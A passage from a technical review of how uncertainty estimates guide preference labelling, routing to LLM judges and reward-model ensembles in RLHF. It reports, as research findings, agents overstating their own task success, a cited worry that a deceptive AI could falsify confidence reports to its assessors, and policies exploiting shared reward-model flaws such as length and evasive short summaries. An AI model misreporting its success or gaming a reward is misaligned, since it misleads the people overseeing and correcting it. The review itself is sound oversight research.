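In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the combined method on newer models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The policy wrote new responses throughout training, and the labels came from various reward models or from models in the GPT-5 family. The method did not consistently beat random selection on harmlessness, helpfulness or instruction following. With Qwen3-1.7B as the policy, it did about as well as random selection under one strong reward model and worse under GPT-5-mini. Each cycle of selecting data and updating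 the policy took about 20 times as long as with random selection.

The selection method seemed to protect one fragile model, Gemma-2B, from losing general ability. When Oh and colleagues trained it to be harmless using labels from a safety reward model, random selection lowered its average accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 points across runs because only some runs collapsed. With the selection method, the average changed by only 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The difference was much smaller for the other models, and the selection method never meaningfully improved win rate.

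Oh and colleagues suggest that modern language models have already learned so much that a random sample of their own responses is informative enough. Their results fit that explanation, but they tested only one selection method, which selects for large differences in implicit reward. Its failure is weak evidence about methods that select for disagreement between reward models.

### Fewer labels from the same pool

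In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) used an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters. They worked with the same human-labelled summaries as Gleave and Irving, and they too found that choosing comparisons by expected information gain was no better than choosing at random on Reddit posts.

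They attribute this failure largely to repetition. The pool contained only about 14,000 different prompts, so each appeared in six to seven comparisons on average. In a typical batch chosen by information gain, only about 70 percent of the prompts were distinct. The same problem arose in the earlier example, where versions of one tax question filled the batch.

Melo and colleagues' method, BAL-PM, adds a term that favours unfamiliar prompts:

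score = information gain + β(log D − ψ(n + 1)/d)

D is proportional to the distance between a prompt's embedding and its k-th nearest neighbour among all the prompts, so it is large in sparse regions. Here n is the number of prompts already selected within that neighbourhood, and d is the embedding's number of dimensions. The digamma function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm. Selecting a prompt raises n for nearby prompts, which lowers their scores even before anyone has answered.

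BAL-PM needed 33 percent fewer labels than random selection to reach the same quality on Reddit posts. On news articles, which were not part of the training data, it needed 68 percent fewer. The reduction on Reddit posts stayed between 31 and 33 percent with base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. Selecting by information gain alone still didn't beat random selection with these larger models.

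These savings are especially valuable evidence because the labels came from people. At five minutes per comparison, a third of 10,000 labels is about 280 hours of work. However, Melo and colleagues measured how well the reward model predicted human choices and did not train a policy with it. Part of the saving may also be specific to this dataset, because random selection kept picking posts that already had labels. A developer whose prompts are all different would lose less by choosing at random.

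### Choosing between new responses

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* reports a much larger saving, with simulated labels. Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, wrote 100 responses to each randomly chosen prompt, and the system selected two for comparison. The labels came from a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on human preference data.

The most successful rule was double Thompson sampling, which uses Thompson sampling to choose both responses. If both draws give the same response, the system draws another ensemble member for the second choice. The ensemble had only ten members, each a small head on the same frozen network. Double Thompson sampling matched the results of 30,000 comparisons between randomly sampled responses with about a tenth as many comparisons.

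That gain could come from using uncertainty or from asking about better responses, since double Thompson sampling does both. Asking about better responses could help because the team tested each reward model by having it pick the best of 100 responses, and training on comparisons between average responses is poor preparation for that task. Boltzmann exploration, another rule for choosing queries, helps separate the two explanations. It also favours responses with high predicted rewards, but it uses a single reward model without uncertainty estimates. Double Thompson sampling did much better, so the uncertainty estimates contributed a good part of the gain.

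The kind of uncertainty also mattered. Selecting the two responses whose predicted preference varied most across the ensemble worked very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. The team suggests that this rule kept gathering information about responses already known to be poor. A developer who tested it only on a small budget would have overestimated its value.

The experiments in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* kept the language model fixed. They show savings when training a reward model for best-of-100 selection, but not how much of those savings would remain under reinforcement learning. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* reports positive results from Thompson sampling when the language model does change during training.

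Melo and colleagues describe two other methods that use uncertainty to construct the question. Mehta and colleagues generate one of the two responses so that the comparison is as uncertain as possible. Ji, He and Gu select pairs of responses for which an optimistic estimate of the difference in reward is smallest, and they also use an uncertainty estimate to reduce the number of queries.

Asghari and colleagues say that earlier work, including both of these methods, achieved two- to fivefold gains. That range is only a rough guide, since they also apply it to *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, a paper three of them co-wrote that reports a tenfold gain.

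### A tenfold saving during reinforcement learning

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari and colleagues trained the policy as well as the reward model. They began with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 different prompts on topics such as writing, coding, mathematics and science. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, giving 120 possible pairs. The system requested a label for the pair whose predicted preference varied most across the 100 ensemble members. It updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels.

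This method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that ordinary offline training reached with 200,000. Offline training collected all its comparisons from the starting policy, trained a reward model on them and only then optimized the policy.

The two versions differ in more than their use of uncertainty, so Asghari and colleagues also tested two intermediate ones:

| Version | Who writes the responses | How the system chooses a pair | When the models change |
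|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | At random | After all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Latest retrained policy | At random | Every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Current policy | At random from 16 responses | Every 64 labels |
| Uncertainty-guided | Current policy | Greatest variance among 16 responses | Every 64 labels |

The difference between the last two versions measures the effect of using uncertainty. Both update the policy in the same way, with a single main reward estimate. The uncertainty-guided version has a more complex output head, but the team found that such a head didn't improve the other versions.

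All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and the uncertainty-guided version did best. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online training and uncertainty each bring very large gains. But their tenfold saving in labels compares the best version with the offline one, so it includes both gains and shouldn't be credited to uncertainty alone. They plot separate curves for the online and uncertainty-guided versions but don't state how many fewer labels the uncertainty-guided version needs.

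Online training worked this well only after a change to the policy update. For each response, the update uses the predicted probability that the response beats another, minus 1/2, so responses expected to win become more likely and those expected to lose become less likely. With this rule alone, performance eventually collapsed. Adding a small positive constant to every update prevented the collapse without lowering the learning rate. Asghari and colleagues also tried training the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, but this was not competitive. That may be relevant to the weak results with DPO, though they did not test the selection methods used there.

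In these experiments, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback supplied the choices instead of people. The same model judged the final policies, so if it overrated a certain kind of answer, a policy that learned to write such answers would appear to have improved.

Because the system asked about every prompt, the saving came from better questions, not from skipping prompts that needed no label.

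Asghari and colleagues also predict that, with 1 million labels, their method would match offline training with 1 billion. This thousandfold gain is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

to the results of each version, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. One billion labels is 5,000 times as many as the offline experiment used. Between 20,000 and 1 million labels, the predicted gain grows 100-fold while the number of labels grows only 50-fold. The prediction therefore depends heavily on small differences between the fitted exponents, and on the assumption that both curves keep the same shape.

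### Why do the results conflict?

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Source of labels | Responses | What the rule selected | Result compared with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | People | Existing | Prompts and pairs together | No significant gain |
| Melo and colleagues, information gain only | People | Existing | Prompts and pairs together | No gain on Reddit posts, some on news |
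| Melo and colleagues, BAL-PM | People | Existing | Prompts and pairs, with varied prompts | 33 and 68 percent fewer labels |
| Afrin and Shihab | AI judges | New | Prompts | Inconclusive |
| Muldrew and colleagues | GPT-4 | New | Prompts, then pairs | Win rate 1 to 6 percent higher |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-5 models | New | Prompts, then pairs | No consistent gain |
| *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* | Reward model | New | Pairs only | About 90 percent fewer labels |
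| Asghari and colleagues | Reward model | New | Pairs only | Better, but no separate figure for the saving |

The best-supported explanation is that uncertainty is a poor guide to which prompts to ask about unless something else keeps the prompts varied. Melo and colleagues tested this by adding a term that favored varied prompts while keeping the dataset, labels and ensemble the same. With that change, a method that had failed on Reddit posts reduced the number of labels needed. The two experiments by Google DeepMind teams avoided the problem by drawing prompts at random and using uncertainty only to choose between responses. Muldrew and colleagues found a modest gain that is an exception, but it did not hold up in tests by Oh and colleagues.

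Gleave and Irving's explanation, that ensemble members built from one pretrained model are too similar, is harder to assess. It can't be a general rule, because *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* achieved its tenfold saving with ten heads on a single frozen network. But that team kept the heads different by penalizing them for moving away from their different starting weights, and Asghari and colleagues gave each member its own fixed random network. Gleave and Irving relied on new final layers and different samples of the data. None of these teams tested its selection method with and without these measures, so it's unclear how much they matter.

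Starting from a network already trained on preferences might also help. Melo and colleagues built their ensembles on language models without this training, and the lack of it put small heads at a disadvantage in *RewardUQ*.

Asking about uncertain cases can beat asking at random even without new responses, since Melo and colleagues saved labels with existing ones, but Oh and colleagues found no consistent benefit with new ones. New responses may still affect the size of a gain, because they give the system more to choose from. Gleave and Irving's system picked one of 16 existing comparisons at a time. A set of 100 responses to one prompt gives 4,950 possible pairs, some of which are likely to be far more informative than a random pair. No experiment in the table varied only the number of candidates or only whether they were new.

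Simulated labels might be easier to learn from than human ones, perhaps because the simulator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the learning reward model assumes. People disagree in more systematic ways, and an ensemble built on the Bradley-Terry model may wrongly treat such disagreement as something it can learn. The simulated labels are not less noisy. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, the simulated labeller would give the same answer twice for only about 62 percent of comparisons on average, while Melo and colleagues put typical agreement between human labellers at 60 to 75 percent.

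Both savings of about tenfold come from simulated labels, while the largest saving with human labels is 68 percent, or about threefold. But the simulated experiments also used new responses and selected only pairs, so the table cannot show which difference explains the larger savings. No team tested the same selection rule with both human and simulated labels.

Some of the conflict also comes from how researchers report results. Performance usually rises slowly with the number of labels, so a small improvement in quality can correspond to a large saving in labels. On the √log M curve that Aouad and colleagues found, where M is the number of comparisons, a method that scores 10 percent higher than random selection at 20,000 labels does as well as random selection would at 160,000. One team could report this as a 10 percent improvement and another as an eightfold saving in labels. A developer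 with a fixed budget for labels would get the 10 percent improvement.

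## Should a stronger AI judge answer before a person does?

During training, a reward model can be uncertain about more comparisons than a team of labellers could answer in time. An LLM judge (a language model prompted to evaluate responses, often after writing out its reasoning) can answer many of them within a single training step. Developers can send these comparisons to the judge first and ask people only about the ones it can't settle. Sending a case to a more expensive evaluator when the reward model's uncertainty passes a threshold is called routing.

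### Routing inside a training step

Xu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as the judge. It picked the better response in 78.9 percent of the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can detect subtle differences in content despite misleading differences in style. A leading ordinary reward model scored 46.6 percent, which is worse than guessing. But DeepSeek-R1 is slower because it writes out its reasoning before each verdict. It took 5,642 seconds to judge all of RM-Bench, compared with 518 for the team's own pairwise reward model.

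That reward model has 8 billion parameters and learned from 6,766 human-labelled comparisons. For each pair of responses, it predicts the difference in reward and gives an uncertainty u, which rises with distance from the training data. A training step then works as follows:

1. The policy writes four responses to a prompt, which makes six pairs.
2. The reward model scores each pair in both orders, and the system averages the results so that the order doesn't matter.
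3. If u is at or below the threshold, the system keeps the predicted difference. If u is above it, DeepSeek-R1 decides which response is better or calls a tie.
4. The system converts each verdict into a reward difference.
5. The policy update uses all six differences, whichever model they came from.

The conversion inverts the Bradley-Terry formula. If p is the probability that the first response is better, the reward difference is log(p/(1 − p)). Xu and colleagues set p to 1 − ε when the judge picks the first response and to ε when it picks the second, where ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.01, a win for the first response gives a difference of about 4.6. A tie gives p = 1/2 and a difference of 0.

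The policy update then needs an advantage for each response. With K responses to a prompt, the advantage of response i is its average lead over the others:

A_i = (1/(K − 1)) Σ (r_i − r_j)

where the sum runs over the other responses j, so the pairwise differences are all it needs.

Suppose the reward model puts response A ahead of B by 0.5, ahead of C by 1.0 and ahead of D by 0.8. A's advantage is 0.77, and training makes A more likely. Now suppose u is too high for the pair A and D, so the judge is asked, and it prefers D. With ε = 0.01, the difference of 0.8 becomes −4.6, which outweighs the other two comparisons and lowers A's advantage to −1.03.

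Such a large difference is appropriate only if the judge is almost always right. On the chat section of RM-Bench, DeepSeek-R1 was right 76.8 percent of the time. A probability of 0.768 corresponds to a difference of 1.2, which would give A an advantage of +0.1. So the choice of ε can determine whether the policy learns to write more or fewer responses like A.

Xu and colleagues use only u, the epistemic part of the uncertainty, to decide which pairs to send to the judge, because they expect a judge to help little with pairs that people would disagree on.

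### What routing gained

On fixed benchmarks, routing by uncertainty worked well. The table gives the percentage of RewardBench comparisons that the combined system got right.

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| 1.9% | 88.0 | 87.2 |
| 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 |
| 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| All | 92.3 | 92.3 |

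Uncertainty-based routing sent 42.5 percent of the pairs to the judge and achieved 86 percent of the improvement that the judge could bring. On RM-Bench, sending 44.1 percent of the pairs raised accuracy from 68.0 to 81.9 percent. Random routing reached 77.1 percent, and the judge alone reached 88.1 percent.

The judge also took longer on the uncertain pairs, so comparing the number of calls slightly overstates the method's advantage. Even so, on RewardBench, routing the most uncertain 9.2 percent of pairs to the judge took 245 seconds and was as accurate as routing a random 42.5 percent, which took 541 seconds.

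The gains in training were much smaller. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 20,000 prompts and tested it on benchmarks in which a strong AI model grades the answers. The table shows win rates in percent, with the AlpacaEval figures adjusted for length.

| Policy | Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 24.5 | 22.31 |
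| Reward model only | None | 28.1 | 25.40 |
| Uncertainty-based routing | 6.6% | 28.9 | 26.28 |
| Uncertainty-based routing | 9.0% | 28.9 | 26.34 |
| Uncertainty-based routing | 18.3% | 29.8 | 26.45 |
| Random routing | 6.4% | 26.5 | 25.70 |
| Random routing | 9.3% | 27.7 | 25.14 |
| Random routing | 17.5% | 28.5 | 25.98 |

On Arena-Hard, training with the reward model alone raised the score by 3.6 points, and routing the most uncertain 18.3 percent of pairs added 1.7 more. Routing random pairs, with about as many calls, added 0.4. On a third benchmark, MT-Bench, the best policy trained with routing scored 7.71 out of 10, compared with 7.65 without routing.

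Two of the three random-routing policies scored lower on Arena-Hard than the policy trained without a judge, even though random routing made the reward signal more accurate on both fixed benchmarks. This may be chance, since the team reports a single score for each setting. If so, differences of 1 or 2 points mean little, including the gain from uncertainty-based routing. Alternatively, verdicts worth several points of reward may have outweighed smaller differences that the reward model had estimated well. Uncertainty-based routing would do this less because it overrides the reward model's least reliable estimates. The results fall in a consistent order on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which suggests that the benefit is real but small. The team did not train a policy on the judge's verdicts alone, so it's unclear how large the gain could have been.

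No person answered any of these queries. Xu and colleagues mention sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators as a possible extension, along with using the new labels to retrain the reward model, which stayed fixed throughout. Having an AI judge answer first is attractive because there are so many queries. The run with the most routing required 21,363 verdicts. At the five minutes per comparison that Gleave and Irving assumed, people would need about 1,800 hours to provide them, and the policy would have to wait for the answers at every step.

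### When the judge itself is unsure

A verdict of "better", "worse" or "tied" leaves out how sure the judge is. The system can estimate this by reading the probabilities that the judge assigns to its possible verdicts, asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answers agree, or having the judge state its confidence in words. Training can then use the estimate as a soft label, as a weight on the update, or as a reason to escalate the case.

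A soft label replaces a yes-or-no reward with a probability. Suppose a judge gives four answers to a mathematics problem probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 of being correct. If these are rounded to yes or no, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the first two answers both get an advantage of 0.5 over the group mean. If the probabilities are used as rewards, those advantages are 0.45 and 0.15, so the policy learns less from the second answer, whose correctness is less certain.

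Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way. Their judge is a 27-billion-parameter language model with an added output head that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. It answers whether the final answer is correct, once with "correct" listed first and once with "incorrect" first, and the system averages the two probabilities. A small correction, fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other language models, then turns the average p into the reward:

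r = σ(1.036 · log(p/(1 − p)) − 0.556)

With σ as in the DPO loss, a raw probability of 0.8 becomes a reward of 0.71.

After 100 training steps, the policy's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 72.2 to 76.8 percent, compared with 76.9 percent after training on the correct answers and 72.8 percent after training on random rewards. To test whether better probabilities mattered, the team also trained a policy with the same 27-billion-parameter model's ordinary next-word probabilities, corrected with the same labels. On the answers that the policies wrote during training, the calibration error was 0.141 for the ordinary probabilities and 0.074 for the specialised head. The policy trained with the ordinary probabilities scored 75.5 percent, 1.3 points below the one trained with the specialised head, a difference that could be due to chance. Part of the reason the difference was small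 may be that in 57 percent of the groups all eight answers were right or all were wrong, so the policy could learn little from a better ranking of them.

The calibration did not carry over to harder problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the starting model usually failed, the average reward probability was 0.28, but only 17 percent of the answers were correct. They work for the company that built the judge. They ran each experiment once, and only on mathematics. Mathematics is well suited to measuring calibration because it has answer keys, but developers most need a judge for tasks without them.

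Rubrics extend the idea to tasks without an answer key. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a prompt, such as whether a medical answer tells the user to seek emergency care. Judges usually return only a yes or no for each criterion, so a doubtful verdict counts as much as a certain one. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this as a weakness and proposes weighting each criterion by the judge's uncertainty about it.

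Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used soft verdicts to train a policy. They froze a 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained a linear classifier on its internal activations to predict whether GPT-4o would consider a criterion satisfied, and used the weighted probabilities as the reward. The policy's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. A policy trained on yes-or-no verdicts from an 8-billion-parameter judge reached 0.594, and that judge took 10.7 times as long to produce its verdicts. The soft verdicts may not explain the higher score, because the small judge was also more accurate. Its agreement with GPT-4o's labels on a fixed test set was 0.835, compared with 0.609 for the larger judge.

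Confidence can also serve as a weight when several judges score the same response. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had two language models rate each response from 1 to 5 and read the probability that each judge gave to every rating. From these probabilities they computed the judge's expected rating E and a confidence

c = 1/(1 + variance)

The reward is the average of the judges' expected ratings, weighted by c and divided by 5. Suppose one judge assigns 90 percent probability to a rating of 4 and 10 percent to a 5. Its E is 4.1 and its c is 0.92. The other judge splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5, which gives an E of 3 and a c of 0.2. The weighted average, before dividing by 5, is 3.9, which is much closer to the first judge's E.

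The method also drops a response from both the policy update and the group mean if the two ratings differ by more than a set amount, which was 1.2 points in the medical experiments. The judges in the example differ by 1.1 points, so that response would stay in.

On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, the best policy trained with a single judge scored 0.339. Weighting two judges by confidence did not help by itself, scoring 0.330, but adding the filter raised the score to 0.364. A plain average of the two judges' ratings scored much lower, at 0.295. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the full method scored 0.412 and the best single-judge policy scored 0.406, a difference that was not significant over five training runs.

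The HealthBench gain may be less reliable than it looks. In tests on a 1,000-prompt sample with another pair of judges, policies scored 0.314 without a filter, and 0.273, 0.330 and 0.301 with filters that dropped 2, 5 and 9 percent of responses, respectively. It's hard to see why dropping 2 percent should hurt and dropping 5 percent should help, so chance differences between training runs are probably large. The team also used this sample to choose the threshold, even though it comes from the same benchmark as the final comparison.

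Liu, Harrington and colleagues warn that the filter could discard responses in which one judge correctly spots a safety problem that the other misses. Those responses would be good ones to ask a person about.

*Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback* (2026) keeps doubtful cases but reduces their influence. Its language models both write and answer questions. Each answer's weight in the policy update is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: the question's quality, the confidence of the model that checked the question, and the confidence of the judge that evaluated the answer. The weight never falls below 0.1, so that the policy can still learn from unusual questions and answers.

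Repeated sampling provides a confidence estimate even when a model's probabilities are hidden. *AQA-TTRL* (2025) uses this method to train models that answer questions about audio recordings. The model answers each question several times, and the majority answer becomes the label. The system multiplies the advantage by e^s, where s is the share of answers that agree with the majority. A narrow majority of five out of eight still gets a weight of 1.87, about two-thirds of the 2.72 for a unanimous vote. The votes come from the model being trained, so a mistake it makes every time receives the highest weight.

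Stated confidence is the easiest measure of uncertainty to obtain and seems the least trustworthy. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked AI agents how likely they were to have completed a task. In the worst case, a Gemini model's average estimate was 77 percent, but it had succeeded in 22 percent of the tasks. These agents were assessing their own work, and a separate judge might do better. But a system that asked a person only when stated confidence was low could miss most of the failures.

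All of these training experiments used the judge's uncertainty to change a reward, change a weight or remove a response, and none used it to decide when to ask a person. Xu and colleagues suggest routing in stages, based on the judge's uncertainty as well as the reward model's, but leave it to future work.

### Saving people for the AI's mistakes

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) is a method for labelling a dataset before policy training begins. A language model labels every comparison, and people then correct a small share of the labels. The difficulty is finding the wrong labels without checking them all.

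The method trains a reward model on the AI labels and then uses it to score the same comparisons. The margin for each comparison is the reward of the response that the AI labelled better minus the reward of the other. If the AI labels most easy comparisons correctly, the reward model mainly learns the patterns behind those correct labels. An incorrect label that goes against these patterns will have a small or negative margin.

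A comparison with a margin of 3, for example, keeps its AI label, while one with a margin of −0.5 is a good candidate for human labeling. At −3, the reward model contradicts the AI label so strongly that the system reverses it without human review. The cut-offs come from the points where the sorted margins begin to change sharply. The next reward model trains on the human labels and the AI labels with large margins, and the process repeats for several rounds.

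The margin measures disagreement between a reward model and the AI that labelled its training data. It isn't an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, because a small margin can also mean that the two responses are equally good.

The team tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, and on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. GPT-4o supplied the AI labels. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 74.7 to 89.6 percent with human labels for 6 percent of the conversations, and from 78.8 to 88.0 percent with human labels for 7 percent of the summaries. The improvement per human label was 15.9 times as large as with randomly chosen labels on the conversations and 5.3 times as large on the summaries.

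Much of the method's 15.9-fold advantage over the random baseline probably comes from how it used the human labels rather than which ones it requested. The method repeats each human label, typically four times, in the training data and leaves out AI labels with low margins. The random baseline simply combined its human labels with AI labels for all the other comparisons. Without the repetition and filtering, five rounds of targeted human labels raised accuracy on the conversations from 75.0 to only 75.8 percent. With them, it reached 87.7 percent.

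The accuracies are also well above the typical agreement between human labellers that Melo and colleagues report, so the labels in these tests were probably more consistent than usual. That would make the AI's mistakes easier to find.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues then used the final reward models to relabel the full datasets and trained policies on them with DPO. The table shows the percentage of the time that Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each policy's responses to the starting model's.

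| Labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| AI, with random human labels | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| *RLTHF* | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| Human only | 55.7 | 60.2 |

*RLTHF* did better than labelling everything by hand. The team attributes this to removing noisy labels, which human-labelled datasets also contain. Another possibility is that labels from a single reward model are easier to learn from, or closer to an AI grader's preferences, than labels from many different people.

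The 6 to 7 percent figure applies to a fixed set of responses. During reinforcement learning, the policy keeps generating new ones, and the reward model's margins on those may be less informative. The method still offers a usable rule for that setting, which is to ask a person when the reward model and a stronger judge disagree about a pair. At least one of them is wrong, and the person's label can show which. Xu and colleagues' router doesn't do this, because the judge's verdict always replaces the reward model's.

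### When the judge is confidently wrong

Google DeepMind expects to need AI judges because AI systems may surpass people at most tasks, and Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that human overseers alone could not supervise such systems. An AI judge that helps with oversight must be able to detect when it is uncertain and request guidance. The researchers also want its confidence to be calibrated to the most reliable oversight available. This matters because a judge calibrated to hurried labels could predict those labels very well and still be wrong about which answer is better.

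The idea of calling in a person when a model's confidence is low is older than LLM judges. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) proposed that calibrated confidence reports could trigger more human oversight, but warned that such reports might be harder to obtain from a system that could plan to deceive its assessors.

The scheme can fail even without deception. A case reaches a person only if the reward model and the judge are both uncertain, or if they disagree. If both confidently prefer the same bad response, the case never reaches a person. The next section examines such shared errors, but there are already signs that the reward model and the judge can each be confident and wrong.

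When Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge gave an answer a raw probability above 0.9, it was right 94 percent of the time on a broad test of knowledge but only 74 percent on code. They point out that a judge that reads code without running it can't see every case in which the code would fail. A reward model that only reads the code has the same limitation. In Xu and colleagues' RewardBench tests, sending the stronger judge the 42.5 percent of pairs about which the reward model was most uncertain raised accuracy on safety questions from 89.4 to 90.0 percent, but choosing the pairs at random raised it to 91.6. The reward model may have been confident about many of the safety pairs it got wrong.

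Judges that can run code or look up facts should have fewer blind spots, but they can be swayed by someone else's verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that judges that investigate with tools before deciding changed a substantial number of correct verdicts to match one included in the prompt. This happened with every underlying model and on all five datasets. More capable judges were no less susceptible, and the proprietary ones switched more often when they investigated more, because some of the extra work went into justifying the suggested verdict. A router should therefore not tell the judge which response the reward model prefers, or the judge's verdict may not be independent.

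Passing the hardest cases to people assumes that people will judge them better than the AI does. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports mixed evidence for this. For example, CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in other models' outputs, helped individual reviewers, but reviewers working with it did no better than the model alone. People who get only the cases that a strong AI judge could not resolve may also need more time, better tools or specialist knowledge, which would make each label more expensive.

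Letting a judge answer first still makes sense for most doubtful pairs, because there are so many. But people should spend some of the time this saves checking pairs on which the reward model and the judge confidently agree. If they check 500 of these pairs, chosen at random, and find 25 mistakes, the error rate is about 5 percent, give or take 2 points. Labels can also make the judge's confidence more accurate. About 100 labelled answers to coding problems lowered the calibration error of Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge on code from 0.142 to 0.090. A better-calibrated judge would send more of its mistakes to a person.

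## Do the uncertainty estimates survive optimization against them?

An uncertainty estimate can be accurate at the start of training and misleading by the end, because training changes the responses the policy produces. A policy trained on a pessimistic reward gains most from responses with high scores and low estimated uncertainty. These include good responses of a familiar kind, but also bad responses that the reward model confidently overrates.

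Suppose the pessimistic reward is the score minus the uncertainty, and the policy can write three responses to a prompt:

| Response | True quality | Score | Uncertainty | Pessimistic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0.2 | 3.8 |

The penalty works for B, whose pessimistic reward falls below A's. But C has the highest reward of the three, so training moves the policy towards C. A system that asks a person whenever the uncertainty exceeds 1 would ask about B and never about C.

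A calibration test before training would probably miss the problem. If the original policy writes responses like C once in a million times, a test on 10,000 of its responses has about a 1 percent chance of including one. Reinforcement learning can then make such responses common.

### Reward models that differ from pretraining onwards

One defence is to make the members of an ensemble so different that they rarely make the same mistake. Gleave and Irving suggested building the members from separately pretrained language models, and Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The runs at each size differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then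 fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries consistent with the article. The reward models learned from human preference comparisons for the first two tasks and from examples labelled for whether one text follows from another for the third.

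On held-out data from the training distribution, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones predicted 71.4 percent of the human choices between Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed much more on responses that optimization had selected. When two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both preference tasks. Models with the same pretraining as the one that picked a response rated it higher than models with different pretraining did, even at the largest size. Shared pretraining therefore leads to shared errors, as Gleave and Irving had suspected.

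The team next built ensembles of five reward models. Members of a "pretrain" ensemble differed in their pretraining seed, and members of a "finetune" ensemble differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The team scored the results with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same data. In best-of-n selection of Reddit summaries with the largest reward models, the chosen summary beat the starting policy's 90.0 percent of the time with a pretrain ensemble, 87.3 percent with a finetune ensemble and 85.3 percent with a single model. These ensembles used the mean of their members' scores, which was usually at or near the top of the methods tested. Subtracting the standard deviation or taking the median made little difference, and taking the minimum was generally worse.

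Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further from their starting point and often led to overoptimization, in which the judge's score fell while the training objective still rose. This was most common with single reward models, less common with finetune ensembles, and rarest with pretrain ensembles, where it happened only with the smallest reward models.

The team also prompted PaLM 2, a larger language model not trained on the preference data, to compare responses. PaLM 2 preferred the policies trained with ensembles too, but its ratings fell with further optimization in more cases than the T5 judge's did. The T5 judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it probably shared some of their errors.

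### Flaws that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways in which the trained policies' responses differed from the human-labelled ones. They found five:

| Task | Change during training with a pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | Share of answers in list format rose to about 50 percent, from 8 percent in the preference data |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled |
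| Reddit summaries | Overlap with the wording of the post doubled |
| News summaries | Summaries became much shorter |
| News summaries | Far fewer summaries contained numbers |

The labels gave at most weak support for these changes. Preferred Reddit summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. The news summaries show that a policy can score well by avoiding the task, since a summary with few claims has few chances to contradict the article. Ensembles helped only slightly on that task, probably because every reward model gave high scores to the same short summaries.

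Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembling did not prevent these flaws because all the members rewarded them. The evidence is stronger for length than for lists. Of the five policies each trained on a single member, only three wrote lists about half the time, so the other two members may have had a weaker preference for lists. The ensemble in this analysis also used the mean score, which does not account for disagreement between members. Penalizing disagreement might have discouraged lists somewhat, though the team's other results give little reason to expect a large effect.

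Ensemble members can agree on unfamiliar text because they all extend the same pattern beyond the training data. Suppose five reward models have learned that each extra 100 words adds 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 or 1.10 points, which is roughly right for the lengths in their data. For a response with x hundred extra words, the mean gain is x points and the standard deviation is 0.07x points. Disagreement grows with length, but a reward equal to the mean minus two standard deviations still grows by 0.86 points per 100 words. If the reward is instead the mean minus half the variance, it eventually starts to fall, but only after 20,000 extra words.

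Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that dropout and ensembles of small heads have the same weakness, and recommend methods that represent distance from the training data. SNGP, which Xu and colleagues used for routing, is one such method. Measuring distance should help with summaries twice as long as any in the training data. It is less likely to help with lists, because each list can closely resemble the 8 percent of training responses that were lists. The policy writes lists unusually often, but only a comparison across many responses can detect this.

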